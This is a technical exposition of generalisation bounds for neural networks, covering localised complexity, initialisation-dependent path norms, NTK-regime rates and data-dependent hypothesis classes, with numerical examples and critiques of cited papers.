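| Examples n (d = 20) | Whole class, 2ψ(1) | Local bound, 4r* |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.18 | 0.032 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.018 | 0.00032 |

With 100 times as many examples, the first bound shrinks by a factor of 10 and the second by a factor of 100. The faster rate is the right one for this problem, because with label noise of variance σ², ordinary least squares exceeds the best possible loss by about σ²d/n.

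With noisy labels the best loss is not zero, so the factor 2 in front of L_n would make the bound loose. The method then uses the excess loss over the best model in the class, and the variance of that excess must be at most a constant times its mean. The squared loss meets this condition for bounded outputs and a convex class, but the absolute loss generally does not, which is why the 1/n rate claimed for transformers can't hold for the absolute loss.

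For a high-dimensional class with a norm limit ‖v‖ ≤ M, let λ_k be the mean square of the inputs along their k-th principal direction. Combining the two limits on v bounds the complexity of the errors by

√( (2/n) Σ_k min(r, M²λ_k) ).

If λ_k falls like 1/k², the fixed point is of order n^(−2/3), between the two rates in the table. If the inputs are spread evenly over many more than MB√n directions, the minimum equals M²λ_k at every relevant r, and the formula gives the ordinary linear bound up to a factor of √2. Localisation helps only when the class can vary in few directions on the data.

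### What localisation does for networks

For ReLU networks with p weights and depth D, a quantity of order pD log p replaces the dimension d, so the fixed point is of order pD log p / n up to logarithms. This is a large improvement when examples greatly outnumber weights, but the bound is vacuous otherwise. *The Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning* (2010) uses the method to reach a 1/n rate for representing data by a few learned patterns. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) applies it to deep networks that predict the results of one decision rule from data collected under another, and its fixed point depends on the network's width and depth. Its definition of a sub-root function requires ψ(r)/r, not ψ(r)/√r, to be non-increasing. Under that definition the fixed point need not be unique, since ψ(r) = r qualifies and every r is a fixed point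 of it.

Norm-limited classes have a similar result. For losses whose slope varies smoothly, such as the logistic loss, the 2010 theorem of Srebro and colleagues bounds the gap, up to constants, logarithms and terms for the confidence level, by

√L_n · R + R²,

where R is the complexity of the model class on the worst sample of n inputs. At zero training loss only R² remains. This turns a complexity of 0.02 into 0.0004. But squaring enlarges any number above 1, so the theorem makes matters worse for image classifiers whose norm-based complexity is in the thousands or millions.

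### Distance from the initial weights

Training starts from random weights, and in a wide network it can change the output a lot while moving each weight very little. Suppose each of m hidden neurons has an outgoing weight of size 1/√m and an initial incoming weight vector of length 1. The initial hidden weight matrix then has a Frobenius norm of √m, which is 512 at a width of 2^18. If each neuron's incoming weight vector moves by c/√m in the direction that most raises the output for some input of length 1, each active neuron adds c/m, so the output can change by up to c. The Frobenius distance from the initial matrix is c at any width.

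Limiting the distance of the weights from their starting point gives a much smaller class than limiting their norm. For linear models, the starting point w_0 does not affect the complexity, because the class of all w within distance M of w_0 is the class of all w of norm at most M with the same fixed function added to every member.

Hidden layers are harder because the change in a neuron's output doesn't scale with the change in its weights, so the ReLU rescaling argument fails. If the initial weights give w_0·x = 1 and the change u gives u·x = −1, the output falls from 1 to 0. Doubling u leaves the output at 0, so the change in output is still −1.

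Magen and Shamir (2023), in *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks*, show that the difficulty cannot always be avoided. They study functions f(Wx), where f is a fixed ρ-Lipschitz function, the input x has norm at most B, and W lies within Frobenius distance M of a matrix W_0. If W_0 = 0, the number of examples needed for an accuracy of ε does not depend on the size of W, though it grows exponentially in (ρMB/ε)². If W_0 is not zero, no number of examples is enough for all sizes of W.

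A slightly adapted version of their construction gives a margin of 0.1. Let e_1, …, e_{n+1} be the coordinate vectors and let the inputs be x_i = (e_i + e_{n+1})/√2 for i = 1, …, n. W_0 sends e_i to 0.2 times the i-th of 2n output coordinates and sends e_{n+1} to zero, so W_0x_i identifies i. Training changes only the last column, so that the trained matrix W sends e_{n+1} to a vector c of length at most 1 in the remaining n output coordinates. The unit ball in n dimensions contains 2^n points that are at least 1/2 apart, so the choice of c can encode all n labels. Wx_i then identifies both i and the list of labels, and any two such vectors are at least 0.2 apart. A single 1-Lipschitz function f can therefore map each of them to 0.1 times the i-th label, whatever the labels are.

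The class fits every labelling of n points, for any n, so its complexity never falls below 0.1, even though W stays within distance 1 of W_0 and the spectral norm of W_0 is only 0.2. Magen and Shamir also find a convex f for which this happens. When f is convex and Lipschitz, stochastic gradient descent still comes within ρMB/√n of the best matrix in expectation, so the problem is learnable although no uniform bound holds.

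The function f in these examples mixes all coordinates, whereas an ordinary activation acts on each one separately. For networks with one hidden layer and an ordinary activation, Magen and Shamir prove a bound that depends on the distance from W_0 and the spectral norm of W_0 but not on the width or the input dimension. They assume that the activation has a Lipschitz derivative, which rules out ReLU, and leave open whether this assumption is necessary.

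### The path norm of the change

Lei and Xie remove the smoothness condition at the price of a logarithm of the width. They also replace the Frobenius distance with a smaller quantity, the path norm of the change:

P_Δ = Σ_j |v_j| ‖w_j − w_j(0)‖,

where w_j(0) is the initial weight vector of neuron j. If A limits the length of the vector of outgoing weights and Δ limits the Frobenius distance, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives P_Δ ≤ AΔ. The table compares the three measures at a width of 2^18 with |v_j| = 1/√m and initial vectors of length 1.

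| What training changes | Standard path norm | AΔ | P_Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every neuron moves by 1/512 | about 512 | 1 | 1 |
| One neuron moves by 1 | about 512 | 1 | 0.002 |

For networks with a single output and a ρ-Lipschitz activation, their bound is

R̂_n(F) ≤ (A/n) √( Σ_i Σ_j σ(w_j(0)·x_i)² ) + ρ P_Δ B (4.3 + c_m)/√n,

where P_Δ now stands for its largest value in the class. The factor c_m grows like √log m and is about 12 at a width of 2^18.

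The proof writes the network as the sum of two parts. The first part combines the initial hidden weights with the trained outgoing weights v. It is linear in v, and its complexity is the first term of the bound. The second part, Σ_j v_j ( σ(w_j·x) − σ(w_j(0)·x) ), is the effect of moving the hidden weights from w_j(0) to w_j.

Lei and Xie split the neurons in this second part at a threshold distance a. For a single neuron that moves at most a, the largest signed sum of output changes has a root-mean-square size of at most √5 ρaB√n. Contraction bounds the mean of this largest sum, and the Efron–Stein inequality, which adds up the effects of resampling one sign at a time, bounds its variance. Combining the m neurons by Cauchy–Schwarz multiplies the root-mean-square bound by A√m. Setting a = P_Δ/(A√m) cancels this factor and leaves √5 ρP_ΔB√n.

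For a neuron that moves farther than a, they divide the change in output by the distance moved. The distances and the outgoing weights combine into P_Δ, which multiplies the largest signed sum of any normalised change. To bound that sum, they sort the possible weight vectors into shells within which the distance from w_j(0) varies by at most a factor of 2. Contraction then works within each shell, as it does for a single neuron. There are about m log₂(Δ/a) shells over all neurons, and taking the maximum over them contributes only the square root of a logarithm to the bound. Without the threshold a, arbitrarily small movements would require infinitely many shells.

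They also prove a lower bound for ReLU networks with limits A and Δ. If Δ is at least r_0, the length of the shortest initial weight vector, then

R̂_n(F) ≥ ( A(Δ − r_0)/(4√2 n) ) √( Σ ‖x_i‖² ) + ( A/(2√2 n) ) √( Σ_i Σ_j σ(w_j(0)·x_i)² ).

The first term comes from a network that uses one neuron and switches off the rest. The neuron with the shortest initial vector can reach any weight vector of length Δ − r_0, and single neurons have at least half the complexity of linear functions. The upper and lower bounds match only up to a logarithmic factor because c_m grows with the width, although the abstract describes them as matching up to a constant. The first term vanishes at Δ = r_0, so it gives no information about networks that move less than the length of one initial weight vector.

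### A bound below 1 for 268 million weights

Lei and Xie tested the bound on two binary tasks: telling the digits 1 and 7 apart in MNIST (n = 13,007) and telling airplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10 (n = 10,000). Each image was a vector of length 1 with 1,024 coordinates. They trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer of 2^6 to 2^18 neurons for MNIST and 2^6 to 2^17 for CIFAR-10. They stopped training when the training error fell below 0.1, or after 20 passes through the MNIST data or 50 through the CIFAR-10 data.

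With all constants included, the bound on the generalisation gap stayed below 1 for every width on both tasks. None of the earlier bounds computed alongside it did. The widest network has 268 million hidden weights, about 20,000 per training example. P_Δ hardly changed with the width and was much smaller than the standard path norm. The MNIST bound contains the term 0.074(P_Δ + 1) and stayed below 1, so P_Δ must have stayed below about 12 on that task.

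This is an advance on bounds that exceed the error by many orders of magnitude, but the test was easy. Random guessing is wrong on half the examples in a balanced binary task, so a guarantee is useful only if the training loss and the bound on the gap add up to less than 1/2. The relevant training loss is the ramp loss with γ = 1, which also penalises correct answers with small margins. Lei and Xie give no test errors for comparison.

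Stopping early also keeps the weights close to their starting point. In the deeper MNIST networks that Nagarajan and Kolter trained to large margins, the distance from the starting point grew with n.

The first term of the bound depends on how the random weights are scaled. Lei and Xie state that this term doesn't grow with the width under Kaiming initialisation, a standard Gaussian scheme. That is correct if each hidden weight has variance 2/m, but in the other common variant the variance is 2/d and the term grows like √(m/d), which is 16 at the largest width. Lei and Xie leave the extension to deeper networks open.

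### Gradient descent near the starting point

For deep networks, the sharpest results assume that the weights stay so close to their initial values that the network is almost linear in them:

f_W(x) ≈ f_{W(0)}(x) + ⟨ ∇f_{W(0)}(x), W − W(0) ⟩.

The gradient at the initial weights acts as a fixed feature vector, and neural tangent kernel theory describes the resulting linear model. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, combine this linear approximation with the bound for smooth losses.

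The main assumption is that the linear model separates the training data, meaning that some direction W* of Frobenius norm 1, taken over all layers, satisfies y_i⟨W*, ∇f_{W(0)}(x_i)⟩ ≥ γ for every example. Moving a distance of 2 log T/γ from W(0) in this direction gives a reference network with training loss at most 1/T, where T is the number of training steps. Because the network is almost linear near its starting point, each step of gradient descent brings the weights closer to the reference, apart from a small error. The weights therefore stay in a ball whose radius is of order 1/γ, up to logarithmic factors, throughout training.

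That ball is the class. It has complexity of order D/(γ√n), and the training loss is of order 1/(γ²n), so the bound for smooth losses gives a 1/n rate. A further term, the largest loss in the class divided by n, dominates the dependence on depth. The population loss, averaged over the training steps, is at most of order

D⁶/(γ²n),

up to logarithms. Earlier results for deep ReLU networks had the rate 1/√n, and one with the rate 1/n needed a smooth activation and grew exponentially with depth. The improvement in depth comes from a covering argument, which shows that the network's outputs near the starting point change by a factor of order D² instead of an exponential one.

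The theorem requires an extremely large width, of order n³D¹⁶d/γ⁸ up to logarithms. For n = 50,000, D = 10, d = 784 and γ = 1, that is about 10^33 neurons per layer. With the same values, D⁶/n is 20, so the bound would be vacuous even at that width.

Li and colleagues tested the 1/n rate on synthetic data in which the label depends on two of d coordinates. Their networks had one hidden layer of 128 neurons. The test error was about 0.15d²/n, which is consistent with the theory because 1/γ is of order d for these data. With d = 6, n = 64 and 1/γ = 6, the theorem would require a width of about 10^12, ignoring constants and logarithms. The experiment supports the rate at a width far below what the proof requires, but it did not test deep networks or natural images.

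### Spaces of deep functions

The path norm ignores cancellation, so it can differ between networks that compute the same function. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* defines a norm on the function itself. For ReLU, let U_1 be a set of linear functions of the input with bounded weights and offsets. For D ≥ 2, let U_D contain all sums Σ v_k σ(f_k) in which each f_k belongs to U_{D−1} and Σ|v_k| ≤ 1, and the limits of such sums. The norm of f at depth D is the smallest c for which f/c lies in U_D.

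This norm never exceeds the path norm of any network that computes f. The class of functions with norm at most 1 has complexity at most

2C √( (D log 2 + log(d + 1)) / n ),

where C depends on the inputs and on U_1. The proof is the exponential peeling that gives the √D bound. Activations such as GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, change shape when their input is rescaled, so the definition includes σ(sa)/s for every scale s > 0. The proof then has to cover a range of scales at each layer, which adds logarithmic factors.

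With a single input coordinate, depth adds almost nothing to the class. Every function in U_D is a fixed constant c_0 times a function in U_2, whatever D is. The absolute changes in slope of a function in U_2 add up to at most 1. A zigzag with K teeth of height h on the interval from −1 to 1 has absolute slope changes that add up to about 4hK², so h is at most c_0/(4K²) at any depth. For a thousand teeth, that is c_0 divided by four million. Deep networks can produce rapid oscillations with few neurons, but they do it by multiplying the scale from layer to layer, which increases the norm. The same limit applies along any line through a higher-dimensional input space. However, depth does add functions when the input has more than one dimension. For example, a pyramid of the form max(0, a − ‖x − c‖₁) can belong to U_3, although its norm at depth 2 is infinite.

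The improvement comes from measuring the function instead of the weights, and the argument uses nothing about how training works. The norm is a minimum over all networks that compute f, so it is hard to evaluate for a trained classifier. The classifier's path norm gives an upper limit, but for ResNet18 that limit again gives a bound 30 orders of magnitude too large.

*On Compatible Generalization Bounds of Deep Residual Networks* (Huang, Sun and Wu, 2026) restricts the architecture to obtain a bound whose leading term doesn't depend on depth. Each of the D residual layers adds to its input a correction multiplied by T/D, where T is fixed. If one layer can stretch a signal by a factor of at most 1 + cT/D, with c constant, then D layers can stretch it by at most e^(cT), however large D is. Standard residual networks don't have the factor 1/D, so the result doesn't apply to them directly.

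### Classes that depend on the sample

The smallest possible class contains only the trained model and has Rademacher complexity zero, yet a classifier that memorises the training labels has a generalisation gap of 1/2. The symmetrization proof fails here because it swaps training examples with ghost examples, and a class chosen from the data changes with each swap.

*Hypothesis Set Stability and Generalization* (Foster, Kale and colleagues, 2019) makes the argument work for data-dependent classes that change little when one training example changes. It requires every model in the old class to have a counterpart in the new one with nearly the same loss on every input. The resulting bound has two terms, one for this instability and one for the complexity of the data-dependent classes. It reduces to the ordinary Rademacher bound when the class is fixed in advance, and to the classical bounds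 for stable algorithms when the class contains one model. *Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets via PAC-Bayesian Theory* (2024) instead treats the class as a random object and uses PAC-Bayes bounds to account for its dependence on the data.

In *Generalization Guarantees via Algorithm-dependent Rademacher Complexity* (2023), Sachs and colleagues build the class from the training algorithm and two independent samples of size n. Each pattern of n signs defines a mixed sample, whose i-th example comes from the first sample if the i-th sign is +1 and from the second if it is −1. The class contains the models that the algorithm returns on all 2^n mixed samples.

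This class makes symmetrization valid again. For any pattern of signs, the mixed sample is an ordinary training set and the leftover examples are an ordinary test set. Swapping a pair changes the sign pattern but not the class, because the class contains the model trained under every pattern. The expected gap of the trained model is therefore at most twice the expected complexity of the class on one of the two samples.

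For the memorising classifier, this bound is exact. A model trained on a mixed sample has zero loss on the examples it stored and errs on the others when the true label is 1, which happens half the time. The class therefore includes every combination of 0 and 1 losses on half of the sample, so its complexity is 1/4 and the bound is 1/2, which equals the true gap. Nagarajan and Kolter's paired-sample argument doesn't apply to this class either, since negating every noise vector in a sample doesn't produce a mixture of two independent samples.

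The bound covers only the expected gap, and evaluating it exactly could take 2^n training runs. Another approach is to try to show that the algorithm returns few different models. If it returns at most N on the mixed samples, Massart's lemma bounds the expected gap by √(2 log N / n) for a loss between 0 and 1. To get this below 0.1 with n = 50,000, log N must be at most 250. The trained network could then contain only about 360 bits of information about the 50,000 choices between the two samples.
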